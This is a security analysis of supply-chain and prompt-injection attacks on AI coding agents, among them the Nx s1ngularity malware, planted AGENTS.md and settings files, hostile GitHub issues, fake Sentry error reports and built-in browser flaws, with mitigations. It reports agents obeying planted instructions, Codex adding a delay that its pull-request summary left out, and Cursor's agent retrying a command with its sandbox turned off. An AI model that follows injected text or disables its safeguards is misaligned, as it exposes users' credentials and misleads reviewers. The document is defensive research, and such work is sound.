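Six weeks later, on 26 August 2025, an attacker began publishing malicious versions of Nx that used the same idea, this time with a working call to an installed agent. Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects, and developers download it more than four million times a week from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The attack is known as s1ngularity, after the names of the repositories in which the stolen data appeared.

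The attacker had stolen a publishing token from the project's build pipeline. According to the Nx maintainers' explanation, summarised in Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025), an automatic check on pull requests could be made to run code with elevated rights, and the attacker used it to start the publishing workflow and send the token to an outside address. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) reports an estimate that Claude Code had written the flawed check, which a contributor had added five days before the attack. However, no agent took part in stealing the token.

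The malware ran as an install script, a program that npm starts automatically when it installs a package. Some victims never installed Nx themselves. When they opened their editor, an extension called Nx Console fetched the latest version of the package to check its version number, which ran the malware. Most of the infected machines seem to have been developers' own computers, but Wiz also saw the malware run in build pipelines.

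The script exited on Windows. On macOS and Linux, Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, found that it worked in several steps:

- It looked for the terminal agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and started each one it found with approvals turned off.
- It told the agent to search the disk for files likely to hold secrets and to write their locations, but not their contents, to a list.
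- It took the user's GitHub token and npm settings itself, along with all environment variables, which are values that programs receive at start-up and which often include passwords.
- It opened every file on the agent's list and copied the contents.
- It used the stolen GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's own account, and uploaded everything there.

It also added a shutdown command to the files a terminal reads when it opens, so each new terminal window tried to turn the computer off.

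An agent used in this way has to meet only one of Willison's three conditions for data theft, which is access to private files. The malware gave the agent its task and sent the data out, so an agent with no network tools would have worked just as well.

Docker points out that most credential stealers bring their own scanner and a fixed list of places to look, while this one used an agent that was already installed, logged in and allowed to read the developer's files. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that an agent is also more flexible and may escape detection, since security software treats it as a legitimate tool. However, using an agent makes the attack less reliable, because more things have to go right.

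### How often the agents cooperated

Wiz and the security company GitGuardian both collected the published data before GitHub removed it. Their counts differ. GitGuardian (2025) mostly used data from the first day of the attack, while Wiz's fuller analysis came after later phases.

| Measure | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Victims with at least one of the agents | About 50 percent | 33 percent |
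| Result of the agents' searches | Files leaked from 225 users, in a sample of over 1,000 cases | 95 of 366 targeted systems wrote the list |
| Distinct secrets leaked in the first phase | More than 2,000 | 2,349, about half of them still valid |
| Private repositories made public in the second phase | More than 6,700 | 10,767 |

GitGuardian and Wiz both put the agents' success rate at around a quarter, but they seem to mean different things. GitGuardian's 95 systems are 26 percent of those with an agent. Wiz says the agents succeeded in under a quarter of cases, which matches its 225 users only if "cases" includes victims with no agent. About half of Wiz's victims had one, so its figures would imply that closer to 40 percent of the agents produced something. Neither company explains the gap. GitGuardian counted lists and Wiz counted leaked files, but that alone should not make Wiz's rate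 higher, since the malware needed the list to find the files.

The searches failed for several reasons. According to Wiz, almost a quarter of the Claude runs ended in a refusal, and Gemini refused less often. Some runs stopped earlier because the user had no credit left or wasn't logged in, or because Claude Code required a person's approval before it would skip its permission checks. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini was limited by default to its working folder. In many other runs, with all three agents, the search covered only the folder where Nx was installed and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

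GitGuardian called the refusals a potentially valuable security control. They helped, but the attacker was already working around them. Wiz found at least three versions of the malware within the few hours of the attack, with different prompts. One version presented the search as an authorised security test, which made refusals more common. A later one described it as a plain file search. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) reports that the researcher Paul McCarty counted at least four prompts and found in his own tests that agents sometimes ignored their safeguards. A request to list configuration files isn't obviously malicious, and developers make similar requests every day. The models have since been replaced, so the refusal rates are weak evidence of how current agents would respond.

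### Who found the 20,000 files

Accounts of the attack often mention about 20,000 stolen files, but they disagree about whether the agents or the malware found them. The confusion probably began with Wiz's first report, *s1ngularity* (2025), which listed "roughly twenty thousand files" beside the stolen tokens and cloud credentials without saying how the attacker had obtained each.

The agents found the files, and the malware copied and uploaded them. In the code that Gooding and colleagues examined, this part of the upload takes files only from the list the agent wrote. This is consistent with Wiz's later analysis, which includes the 20,000 files in its assessment of the agents' searches. Those files came from 250 cases, an average of about 80 per case.

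Several reports say that the malware stole developers' login keys for servers. Its code had no separate routine for copying them, so it could take a key from disk only if an agent had put the key's location on the list.

Most of the damage did not depend on the agents. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in all 20,000 files, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms, and no sign that the agents had helped anyone steal cryptocurrency. The tokens that the malware took directly did far more harm. On 28 August, attackers began using stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in these repositories, 11,168 of them valid. Three days later, attackers used two compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

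Slow revocation made this possible. GitHub disabled the first repositories on the morning of 27 August, but almost 90 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked a day later. The share fell to about 5 percent only after GitHub revoked the tokens in bulk around 30 August. Npm made two-factor authentication compulsory for the Nx maintainers and stopped accepting publishing tokens for their packages.

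### Editor extensions, with and without an agent

The method appeared again in February 2026, in an extension for the security scanner Trivy. Versions 1.8.12 and 1.8.13 on Open VSX, a public registry of editor extensions, contained code that was missing from the project's public repository. According to Plushcap's *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, a summary of research by the security company Socket, this code started local coding agents in highly permissive modes and had them inspect the system.

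In the Trivy extension case, the attacker seems to have given the agents more of the work than in the Nx case, where the prompts asked only for a list of files. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), a record from Google's open-source security team, the prompt in the Trivy extension was meant to gather sensitive information and publish it through a GitHub repository. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* likewise describes code that used a local agent to collect data and send it out. An agent without network access would have been much less useful to this attacker.

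Other malicious extensions don't use a model. In June 2025, a blockchain developer who worked in Cursor lost about $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension for the programming language Solidity. Kaspersky's *How installing a fake extension from Open VSX led to cryptocurrency theft* explains that Cursor users depend on Open VSX, which checks extensions less strictly than Microsoft's marketplace. SC Media reported that the extension had no working features and installed a program that collects browser, email and wallet data.

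This theft falls just outside the class because the attacker neither altered an agent nor called one. The victim used an AI editor, but the same extension could have stolen from a user of an ordinary editor. The theft would belong in the class if the same code had arrived in an altered copy of an agent's own extension. The model would still have played no part, but the user would have trusted the attacker's code as part of the agent.

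Such a substitution is plausible. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs the registry, confirmed in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that developers had accidentally exposed a small number of publishing tokens. An attacker with such a token could publish under the real developer's name, so users would have no fake name to notice.

### What an access declaration could have limited

Suitable access rules would have been easy to write in advance. The Nx malware looked for login keys, wallets and files with passwords, most of which are kept in well-known places. The Amazon Q prompt told the agent to start deleting files in the user's home folder. The rules wouldn't have blocked legitimate tasks, because installing a build tool doesn't require a login key and opening an editor doesn't require permission to empty the home folder.

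Deny rules depend on the agent to enforce them, and an attacker may control the agent. Someone who alters the agent can remove its check of the rules without changing the settings file. kenhuangus, in *Coding Agent Security*, describes this kind of compromise as "upstream of any authorization layer". A sandbox that the agent sets up for itself has the same weakness, because a tampered agent can skip the setup.

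Access limits are a little more likely to help when the attacker calls a genuine agent, as in the Nx attack. The agent still applies its rules, except those that the attacker can switch off at the start, as the Nx malware did with approval prompts. In almost a quarter of Gemini's runs, its limit to the working folder stayed on and stopped the search, which is the best evidence from these cases that an enforced limit can work. But malware running under the user's account can also edit the user's settings before it calls the agent, so settings that only an administrator can change are safer.

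Deny rules on reading would have given limited protection. The Nx malware prompted agents to list the locations of files, and Claude Code's deny rules miss commands that search a whole folder. The list could therefore include a login key that the agent was forbidden to open. The malware then opened the key itself, and the agent's rules did not apply to it.

An operating-system limit can still hold in both situations if something other than the compromised program sets it. For example, a developer could run the editor and its agents in a container or virtual machine that holds only the project. A tampered extension would then start inside those limits and could not reach the login keys outside, though it could still delete the project.

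Claude Code's sandbox offers some of this protection if Claude Code itself is genuine. If a developer had asked it to install Nx with the sandbox on, the sandbox's limits would have applied to the install script and to any agent the script started. With the default settings described earlier, the malware could not have added the shutdown command to files in the home folder. It could have read the login keys there, unless the developer had blocked read access to the home folder. Blocking access to folders would not have hidden environment variables, because they are not files.

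Network limits might not have stopped the upload, because the data went to GitHub, which many developers have to allow. The sandbox would not have protected anyone who installed Nx from an ordinary terminal, or whose editor extension fetched it in the background.

The cloud resources in the Amazon Q case need another kind of limit, because a cloud provider deletes a database when a request carries credentials that allow it, whatever the file permissions on the developer's laptop. The developer can keep those credentials out of the agent's reach or, if the work requires cloud access, use an account that isn't allowed to delete anything.

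Some simple precautions outside the agent would have prevented more of the harm. Snyk recommends turning off npm's install scripts by default, which would have kept the Nx malware from starting on installation. Kurmi describes a check that rejects package versions less than two days old. Npm removed the malicious versions of the main Nx package a little over four hours after the first one appeared, and Amazon Q 1.84.0 was the newest release for 31 hours, so a similar delay on all updates would have kept users from installing either. But it would also delay security fixes by two days unless someone made an exception for them.

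## Instructions and settings planted in project files

Besides source code, a project folder may contain notes for people, instruction files for agents, and settings that specify which programs an editor or agent starts. In the second threat class, an attacker plants instructions or settings in one of these files and waits for a developer to open the folder. The file may arrive with a copied repository, an update to a familiar project, a package the project depends on, or an ordinary download.

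Planted settings can make the agent program run a command as soon as the folder opens, before the model has read anything. Planted instructions work through the model, which treats them as guidance and then directs the program to carry out the harmful action. Tenable, a security company, makes a similar distinction between settings that run a command at the start of a session and rules files that models follow. Better training might lead a model to refuse planted instructions, but it can't prevent a command that the program runs before the model is involved.

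### Why opening a folder is the decisive moment

Copying a project to a computer does not normally run any of its code. The danger begins when a program opens the folder and acts on its contents. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra list opening a project, starting a debugger and rebuilding a container among the routine steps that can run an attacker's commands.

Many editors and agents therefore ask whether the user trusts a folder. Developers often open a folder to find out what is in it, so they have to answer before they know. A single answer may also cover every settings file in the project, including files that a later update adds. According to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, developers click through these one-time prompts without reading them. SafeDep sells protection against such attacks and gives no measurements, but Anthropic's test with paid testers is consistent with the claim.

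Claude Code's warning about trusting a folder protects less against planted instructions than against planted settings. The Hacker News (2026) notes that settings files trigger the warning but a README doesn't. A README is the introductory text found in almost every project, and an agent will often read it before starting work. If each one triggered a warning, users would soon ignore it, as they do other prompts.

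### Settings that start programs

A flaw in Amazon Q, CVE-2026-12957, let an attacker run commands on a developer's computer through a single settings file. Amazon Q read the list of MCP servers to start from a file in the open project, and each entry was a command to run. According to Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution*, Amazon Q ran these commands without asking. The programs it started inherited the developer's environment variables, which often include cloud credentials. In Wiz's test, a command in the planted file captured details of the developer's active AWS session.

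Although the attack uses MCP, it belongs in this section because the settings file came with the project. The attack was a demonstration, and CIRCL's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-12957 (GCVE-0-2026-12957)* (2026) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that listed no exploitation.

AWS and Wiz disagree about whether the user had to trust the folder first. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), the attack required the user to trust the workspace when prompted. Wiz says there was no consent prompt for the servers and no trust check to protect untrusted folders. In an earlier article in The Hacker News (2026), the developer opens the repository and trusts the workspace, and Amazon Q then carries out the remaining steps. That would explain part of the disagreement, since the editor could have shown a general prompt about the folder while Amazon Q showed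 none about the commands. It doesn't establish whether untrusted folders were safe, though this matters little for developers who trust most folders without much thought.

AWS deployed the fix on 12 May 2026, about three weeks after Wiz reported the flaw. Amazon Q now asks the user before starting MCP servers listed in a project. AWS's June bulletin also covers a second flaw, in which a link inside a project could lead to a file outside the trusted folder. A tool that limits access by folder therefore has to check where such links lead. AWS recommends a later version that fixes both flaws.

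Claude Code had similar weaknesses. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed that a project's settings could run commands and expose the user's Anthropic API key, which gives access to a paid account. One route used hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session. According to VPNCentral's *Claude Code Vulnerabilities Enable RCE and API Key Theft via Malicious Repos*, hooks ran before the trust dialog appeared, and a project could approve its own MCP servers. Anthropic made the repairs between September 2025 and January 2026, according to BeyondMachines.

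The underlying problem is older than coding agents. Wiz's list of related flaws includes one in VS Code itself from 2020 and another in an npm extension from 2021. Agents have added more settings files that can start programs.

Attackers have used such files against real projects. The Miasma worm, malware that steals credentials, affected 121 repositories, according to SafeDep. In one, the attacker added six files in a change disguised as a routine update. One file contained the malware, and the other five were settings for common developer tools, each with the same command to start the malware. Across the campaign, SafeDep found seven kinds of settings file, including files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code. The malware searched for cloud, npm and GitHub credentials and published what it found in public repositories the attacker had created.

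Miasma was an attack on real users. It affected 121 repositories, but that is not the number of developers who lost credentials. The attack also shows how trust in a folder can go out of date, because a developer who had trusted the project months earlier could have received the malicious settings with the next update, possibly without being asked to trust the folder again. Tenable describes a similar setting that stole credentials at the start of each session and spread to every repository the developer's GitHub token could reach.

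The automation file that Google linked to a tracked threat actor worked similarly. When a developer opened the folder in an editor such as VS Code, the file made the editor download and run code. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found strong similarities to campaigns often attributed to North Korean actors, who send IT professionals fake technical challenges. A candidate who receives such a challenge has good reason to open and trust the folder. The file counts as an attack on real users, but Google identified no victim.

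### Settings that redirect the model's traffic

A planted setting can leak data without starting any program. A coding agent sends its model the user's requests and the contents of the files it reads, so a setting that changes where this data goes can send all of it to an attacker.

One of the Claude Code flaws let a project's settings send the agent's requests, together with the user's API key, to an attacker's address before the user had agreed to anything. Check Point, the security company where Donenfeld and Vanunu work, warns that one stolen key could let an attacker read, change or delete files that a whole team shares. Anthropic fixed this flaw in January 2026.

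Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two unrelated settings files on VirusTotal that sent Claude Code's traffic to outside services instead of Anthropic. The company behind one service had no verifiable legal entity and accepted only cryptocurrency. Its settings file also turned off error reports and cost warnings.

These files are weak evidence of an attack. Each one included an API key, which a customer of a discount reseller would need, so some users may have installed the files on purpose. Google reported neither a victim nor a confirmed attacker, and no researcher demonstrated an attack with them. Even willing customers take a risk, though, because the service can read everything that passes through it and, as Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra point out, could send back malicious instructions.

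### Commands that needed no approval

In 2025, researchers found that text in a file could steer Amazon Q into harmful actions through commands classified as safe. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes the flaws and their fixes. Amazon Q ran certain search commands without confirmation, although an attacker could use them to execute other code. It also ran network tests that could leak small amounts of data. Kiro, another AWS coding agent, could be led to misuse its own settings files, which could then run code. All of these attacks were demonstrations.

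AWS responded in each case by requiring confirmation from the user. It did this for the search commands on 17 July 2025, for the network tests on 29 July and for Kiro on 1 August. In Kiro, the confirmation applies only in Supervised mode. The flaw also affected Autopilot mode, so the fix does not help people who use Autopilot to avoid approving each step.

Asking the user to confirm is a weak fix for the other commands too, because the user has to notice that a familiar search command is about to do something unusual. The confirmation prompt at least gives users a chance to stop the attack, which they did not have before.

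Claude Code had a similar flaw. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* explains how planted text could make the agent send out secrets without the user's approval through DNS requests, the lookups that turn website names into network addresses. Anthropic fixed the flaw in June 2025. All these products treated certain commands as harmless because of their names, although the harm depended on how the model used them.

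### Instructions that the model follows

Researchers were demonstrating attacks that used planted instruction files by March 2025. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) showed that hidden text in a rules file could make both products write malicious code. The attack could harm people who later used the software without taking anything from the developer's computer, so limits on reading private files would not have prevented it.

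Text can steer a model without looking like an attack. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI products. They created a project with ordinary setup notes and asked Claude Code to get it running. Claude Code installed the required packages, tried to use the software and got an error message that named a setup command. It ran the command as a routine fix. The setup script then fetched another command from outside the project and executed it, which gave the researchers remote control of the machine with the developer's permissions.

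Hall and Engelbrecht say that every file in the project would pass a review. That seems too generous, since a script that fetches text from elsewhere and executes it is a familiar warning sign. But they are right that no reviewer could have seen the final command, because it was never in the repository and the attacker could change it at any time. A developer who followed the setup notes by hand would have had the same problem, though because the agent ran the script itself, a person had one fewer chance to check it.

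They recommend that agents show users what a setup command will run, including the contents of scripts and anything those scripts fetch. Showing the script would help, but showing what it fetches is less reliable, because the attacker's server could return something harmless during the check and something else during the run. The script therefore also needs limits on what it can do while it runs.

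This case was a demonstration, as eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) says, but an AI-generated explanation in OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* classifies it as an incident that directly harmed developers. An incident count that relied on such labels would include demonstrations as attacks that harmed people.

### The file in the Downloads folder

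The planted AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found in October 2026 reached a real user. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that the company's software stopped the agent because it recognised the malicious package, not the planted text. A new malicious package might therefore have gone unnoticed.

VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) says the AGENTS.md file resembled ordinary engineering guidelines and presented the installation as preparation for the user's task. The file also contained instructions for the agent to change its own configuration. Forever Security says this could let an attacker install malware or steal the agent's login token.

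Downloads is an unusual place to attack a project because a website can save a file there without the user's approval. If the user then starts an agent in that folder, the agent treats the file as the project's guidance. Forever Security showed that this works but doesn't know whether the customer's file arrived that way.

Forever Security tested Codex in an isolated virtual machine with the original file and the real malicious package, and Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90 percent of attempts. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, says that the file tricked Codex into installing malware. This happened in the tests, but not on the customer's machine.

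Forever Security's figures on how many people are exposed are less clear. It says about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, where it counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions. Its customers are companies, so one employee may be enough for a company to count. The same post also says that half of companies have employees who use these agents at all. Both figures can be right only if nearly every company with an agent had someone run it in Downloads.

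Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents are meant to follow an AGENTS.md file in the folder where they start. The agents do work this way by design, but the design could change. Operating systems prompt users for approval before running a downloaded program, and agents could do the same before following a downloaded instruction file. David advises users never to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder they don't control, and to treat instruction files like code they are about to run.

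### Who should deal with a planted instruction file

NVIDIA and OpenAI had discussed a related problem more than a year earlier. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a demonstration by the company's AI Red Team, which tests systems by attacking them. The team wrote a malicious library, used it in a small program that printed a greeting, and asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex worked in an isolated environment with internet access off.

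When the library ran, it detected Codex and wrote a malicious AGENTS.md file into the project. Codex followed the file's instructions and added a five-minute delay to the program. The summary of the resulting pull request didn't mention the delay.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what risk the attack posed beyond that of an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether reviewers could see the change in the diff, which compares the old and new code line by line. NVIDIA replied that AI could help an attack adapt and that manual review of diffs has limits. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the existing risk and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment but argues that agents add a new dimension to the risk.

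OpenAI's position is strong for the case NVIDIA tested. The malicious library was already running code in the project, so it could have added the delay itself even if OpenAI had stopped Codex from following the new file. The delay was also visible to anyone who checked the diff.

However, the agent gave the library abilities that its author would otherwise have had to build in. A model can adapt a harmful change to a project the attacker has never seen and write a plausible explanation for reviewers. If a developer commits the instruction file to the repository, the file will also remain after someone removes the library and will reach colleagues who never installed it. That did not happen in NVIDIA's test, where Git wasn't tracking the file.

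OpenAI's conclusion is most doubtful when the agent has more access than the library, because a planted instruction file can then get around limits that apply only to the library. On an unprotected laptop, both have the developer's rights, so the file adds little risk. But suppose a developer uses Claude Code's sandbox to keep shell commands away from a login key and sets no deny rule for the file tools. A library running in the sandbox can't open the key, but it can write an instruction file in the project, and the model may then open the key with a file tool. An agent that is logged in to the developer's online accounts creates a similar gap.

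Developers are responsible for the packages they choose, and NVIDIA advises them to scan dependencies and pin exact versions. But developers can't easily change how an agent treats a new instruction file. The agent's maker could change this for all users, for example by having the agent ask the user before it follows an instruction file that appeared during the session.

NVIDIA also recommends limiting which files an agent may read and write. Barring only the agent from changing AGENTS.md would not have stopped this attack, because the library wrote the file. NVIDIA also suggests using security software to protect such files from all programs, which fits this attack better.

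### What a user's own limits would have done

Many of the targets in these cases are easy to name in advance. A user can forbid access to login keys, stored cloud credentials and the agent's own login token without interfering with most coding tasks. The agent program needs its token to contact the model, but the model's tools don't need to read it. Commands are harder to restrict, because nearly every project requires installing packages and running setup scripts.

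A user's deny rules are most useful against planted instructions. If the model follows an instruction in a file and tries to open a login key that a deny rule covers, Claude Code refuses the file tool's request, however convincing the instruction was. A script could still open the key.

Deny rules offer little protection against planted settings because they check the model's tool calls, and here the program itself starts the command. A sandbox around the agent's shell may not cover such a command for the same reason. A container or virtual machine that holds the whole editor would still limit what the command can do.

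The table assumes an agent with deny rules like Claude Code's, kept in the user's own settings.

| Case | Evidence | Effect of the user's deny rules | Limit more likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands in an Amazon Q workspace | Demonstration | Little, because the program started the commands | A container without cloud credentials |
| Miasma's settings files | Attack on real users | Little, for the same reason | A container, and GitHub tokens with narrow rights |
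| Google's automation file | Attack on real users, no known victim | Little, for the same reason | A container with network limits |
| Redirected model traffic | Demonstration for the repaired flaw; unclear for Google's samples | Keeps forbidden files out of the traffic | A model address that the project cannot change |
| Amazon Q and Kiro in 2025 | Demonstration | Could protect named files and settings from file tools | Network limits and protected settings |
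| 0DIN's setup script | Demonstration | Little once the script is running | A sandbox with network limits and a closed home folder |
| Instruction file in Downloads | Attack on a real user, stopped before harm | Could protect the agent's settings and token from file tools | Approval for package installation |
| Library that writes an instruction file | Demonstration | None against the delay, because the agent must edit the code | Review of the diff |

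File rules don't cover environment variables. Wiz recommends giving each program that an agent starts only the variables it needs. A developer can also start the editor without cloud credentials and supply them only for tasks that require them. For those tasks, network limits and an account with few permissions can still reduce the harm.

Several of these cases could have led to deleted files, though none centred on deletion. 0DIN's researchers gained all the developer's permissions on the machine, and the Claude Code flaw could have exposed a key to a team's shared files. A ban on reading secrets would not protect the source code from someone who controlled the machine remotely, so the developer would also need a backup that the compromised account couldn't change.

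### Why permissions from the project should not count

An access declaration protects the user only if the attacker can't rewrite it. Because of the Claude Code flaws, a project could list an MCP server and also supply the setting that approved it, which let an attacker approve their own server.

A project's settings should therefore be able to add restrictions but not remove the user's. Permission should come from settings outside the project that neither the project nor the agent can change, so a claim in AGENTS.md that the user has already approved an action should not count as permission.

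Teams have a good reason to object, since shared settings let every developer use the same tools without approving each one separately, and a team may see little risk in a project it wrote itself. But Miasma's settings arrived in legitimate projects, so knowing who owns a project is not enough to trust its settings. It would be safer to show users the exact permissions a project requests and ask again whenever they change. For large organisations, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend rules about which agent files a repository may contain, ideally with an automated review of any change to those files before it is merged. This would also leave individual developers fewer requests to judge.

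## Web pages, issues and error reports read during a task

A developer who ignores every permission that comes with a project can still be exposed to planted text during a task. In the third threat class, a user gives a coding agent a legitimate task, and the agent fetches text that an outsider could have written. Unlike in a build pipeline, the user is present and could in principle stop the agent.

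An attacker needs only a free account to plant text in a public project's issues, whereas a planted project file has to get into the user's folder. The agent also reads fetched text in the middle of a task, after the user has answered any question about trusting the folder. Checking the text beforehand is often impractical, since people ask an agent to go through bug reports so that they don't have to read them all.

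### A public issue and private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an early demonstration using the GitHub MCP server, which by itself meets all three conditions for data theft. The researchers set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple game. They planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Anthropic's desktop app, Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The model, Claude 4 Opus, read the issue, fetched material from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public one. The leaked details included the name of a private project, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

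No program malfunctioned. The server is meant to give an agent access to a GitHub account, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the agent could reach the private repositories because the server works on the user's account. Invariant Labs therefore concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server, and that any agent connected to it was at risk, whichever model it used.

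Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers can avoid the attack by checking what they approve, but the researchers suspect that many choose "always allow". A user who read the prompts would have had a fair chance of noticing the attack, because an agent has no obvious reason to open private repositories to answer a question about a public game.

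In August 2025, GitHub added a check for secrets in the data passing between its MCP server and public repositories (GitHub, 2025). The check protects passwords and access tokens, whose theft would usually do the most damage, but it would presumably have missed everything that leaked in the demonstration, since salaries and travel plans don't look like credentials. The demonstration used the researchers' own account, and there is no known victim.

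### An issue that became the agent's task

RoguePilot, an attack that Orca Security published in February 2026, did not require the developer to ask the agent anything. It used GitHub Codespaces, a service that gives developers ready-made working environments in the cloud. When a developer opened a codespace from an issue, the service passed the issue's description directly to Copilot as a prompt, so Copilot received a stranger's text as its task. Labelling tool results as less trustworthy would not have helped, because the description was not a tool result.

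The attack targeted an access token that Codespaces creates for each environment, usually with permission to read and change one repository. Copilot's file tools were limited to the project folder, and the token was stored outside it. But the limit did not account for symbolic links, and the attacker could supply one through a pull request. The attack sent the token out through an editor feature that automatically downloads a file from a web address written in the project. The attacker could then use the token to take over the repository.

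SecurityWeek reports that the steps needed no approval from the developer, and that GitHub patched the flaw after Orca reported it. Orca describes no attack by anyone else and says GitHub responded promptly. One of Orca's researchers had earlier helped find a similar leak through the download feature in Cursor. Cursor responded by turning the feature off by default, but it was still on in Codespaces.

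### False error reports

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that use it include a public key in their code, which visitors' browsers need to send reports. Anyone who copies the key can send a false report.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack on coding agents through false error reports. Tenet wrote reports containing what looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetched a false report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command it contained. The command ran with all the developer's permissions and installed a package that Tenet controlled, which could then access cloud keys, GitHub tokens and Git credentials.

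Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose keys accepted reports from outside, but they may not all have used a coding agent with Sentry. It also gives a success rate of 85 percent. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) applies that rate to several agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, while Forkast applies it to Claude Code alone. The rate is good evidence that one well-made attack often worked in mid-2026, but it is not an estimate for false error reports in general.

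Tenet says that over 100 agents acted on its reports in controlled testing, and that it confirmed agents running its code at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes several Fortune 500 companies as compromised. That overstates the harm, because running a tester's code is not the same as a theft. But Tenet's results do show that the attack could work at real companies with their own settings, which a demonstration on a test account cannot show.

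Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry declined to fix the cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific piece of text. An attacker can avoid this filter by changing the wording. Sentry's reluctance is understandable, because browsers can use the key only if it is public, and an error report has to include outside text to record what happened on someone else's computer. The makers of coding agents are better placed to stop agents from running commands in error reports unchecked.

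Some of the agents ran the command even though Tenet had told them to ignore untrusted data, so a warning in an instruction file is poor protection. Tenet argues that only a check at the moment the agent acts can catch the attack, because every earlier step is authorised. That conclusion is too strong, and Tenet has an interest in it because it specialises in securing agents. The attack still had to install a package and send data to a stranger's server, and a sandbox with network limits can block either step without judging the agent's intent.

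Tenet later sent a false report to Seer, Sentry's own AI agent. According to SecurityWeek, Seer adopted the report's fake fix as its own and passed it to a coding agent, which trusted Seer and ran the code. A rule against trusting reports from strangers would be hard to apply here, because the coding agent received the advice from a service the developer had chosen. In a laboratory test, Tenet also had one AI agent develop an attack against another. The attacking agent learned something from each refusal about which wording the target would accept, so it could keep revising the attack until it succeeded.

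### A pull request in Azure DevOps

Manifold Security demonstrated a similar attack on Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps in July 2026. The planted instructions were in the description of a pull request. A developer reading the description in a browser would not see them, but an agent asked to review the change would.

As Underhill explains, the agent used the reviewer's permissions, which determined what data was at risk. The author of a pull request in a private project must already have some access to that project, so the attack is most useful to someone with less access than the reviewer, such as a contractor who can propose changes to one project while the reviewer can open several. Microsoft had already built a safeguard against planted text into the server but had not applied it everywhere. Manifold's work was a proof of concept, with no known victim.

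### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser, which the agent uses to preview a website it is building or to read documentation. On 29 October 2026, Forever Security disclosed flaws in the built-in browsers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop.

An ordinary browser is built to treat any page as potentially hostile. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, lists three resulting rules: a page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what the address bar shows. Each company had relaxed the restrictions in its built-in browser so that the AI could preview local projects or see what was on a page, and one of the three rules failed in each product.

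Earlier in the year, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) had described similar weaknesses in browsers with built-in agents. The attacks resembled old ones that browser makers had spent years learning to prevent, and some leaked data from one website to another.

Only the Cursor and Copilot flaws began with a web page. In Cursor, a page could pass instructions to the agent, and the user had to press Enter once to approve what looked like a harmless setup step. The agent then tried to run the attacker's command. Cursor's sandbox blocked the first attempt, but the agent tried again with the sandbox off, although the page had not told it to. In Forever's test the command opened a calculator, but it could have started any program with the developer's permissions. Whether the attack worked depended on the model.

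A web page could make Copilot's built-in browser display a false address, such as that of GitHub's login page. *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent received the false address too. A rule that lets an agent trust certain websites is of little use if the browser gives the agent the wrong address.

An attacker could exploit the flaws in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop through a local file in a project they had prepared, the same route as other planted project files. If the developer opened the file in the built-in browser, the page's code could read files elsewhere on the disk and send them to the attacker. In Forever's test, these included login keys and npm tokens. Deny rules that check a model's tool calls would not have applied, because the page's code read the files, not the model.

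The companies responded very differently:

| Product | What the flaw allowed | Response by the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Running an attacker's command | Repaired on 1 October, three weeks after the report, without a public notice |
| GitHub Copilot | Showing a false address | Repaired on 13 October, before Forever had reported it |
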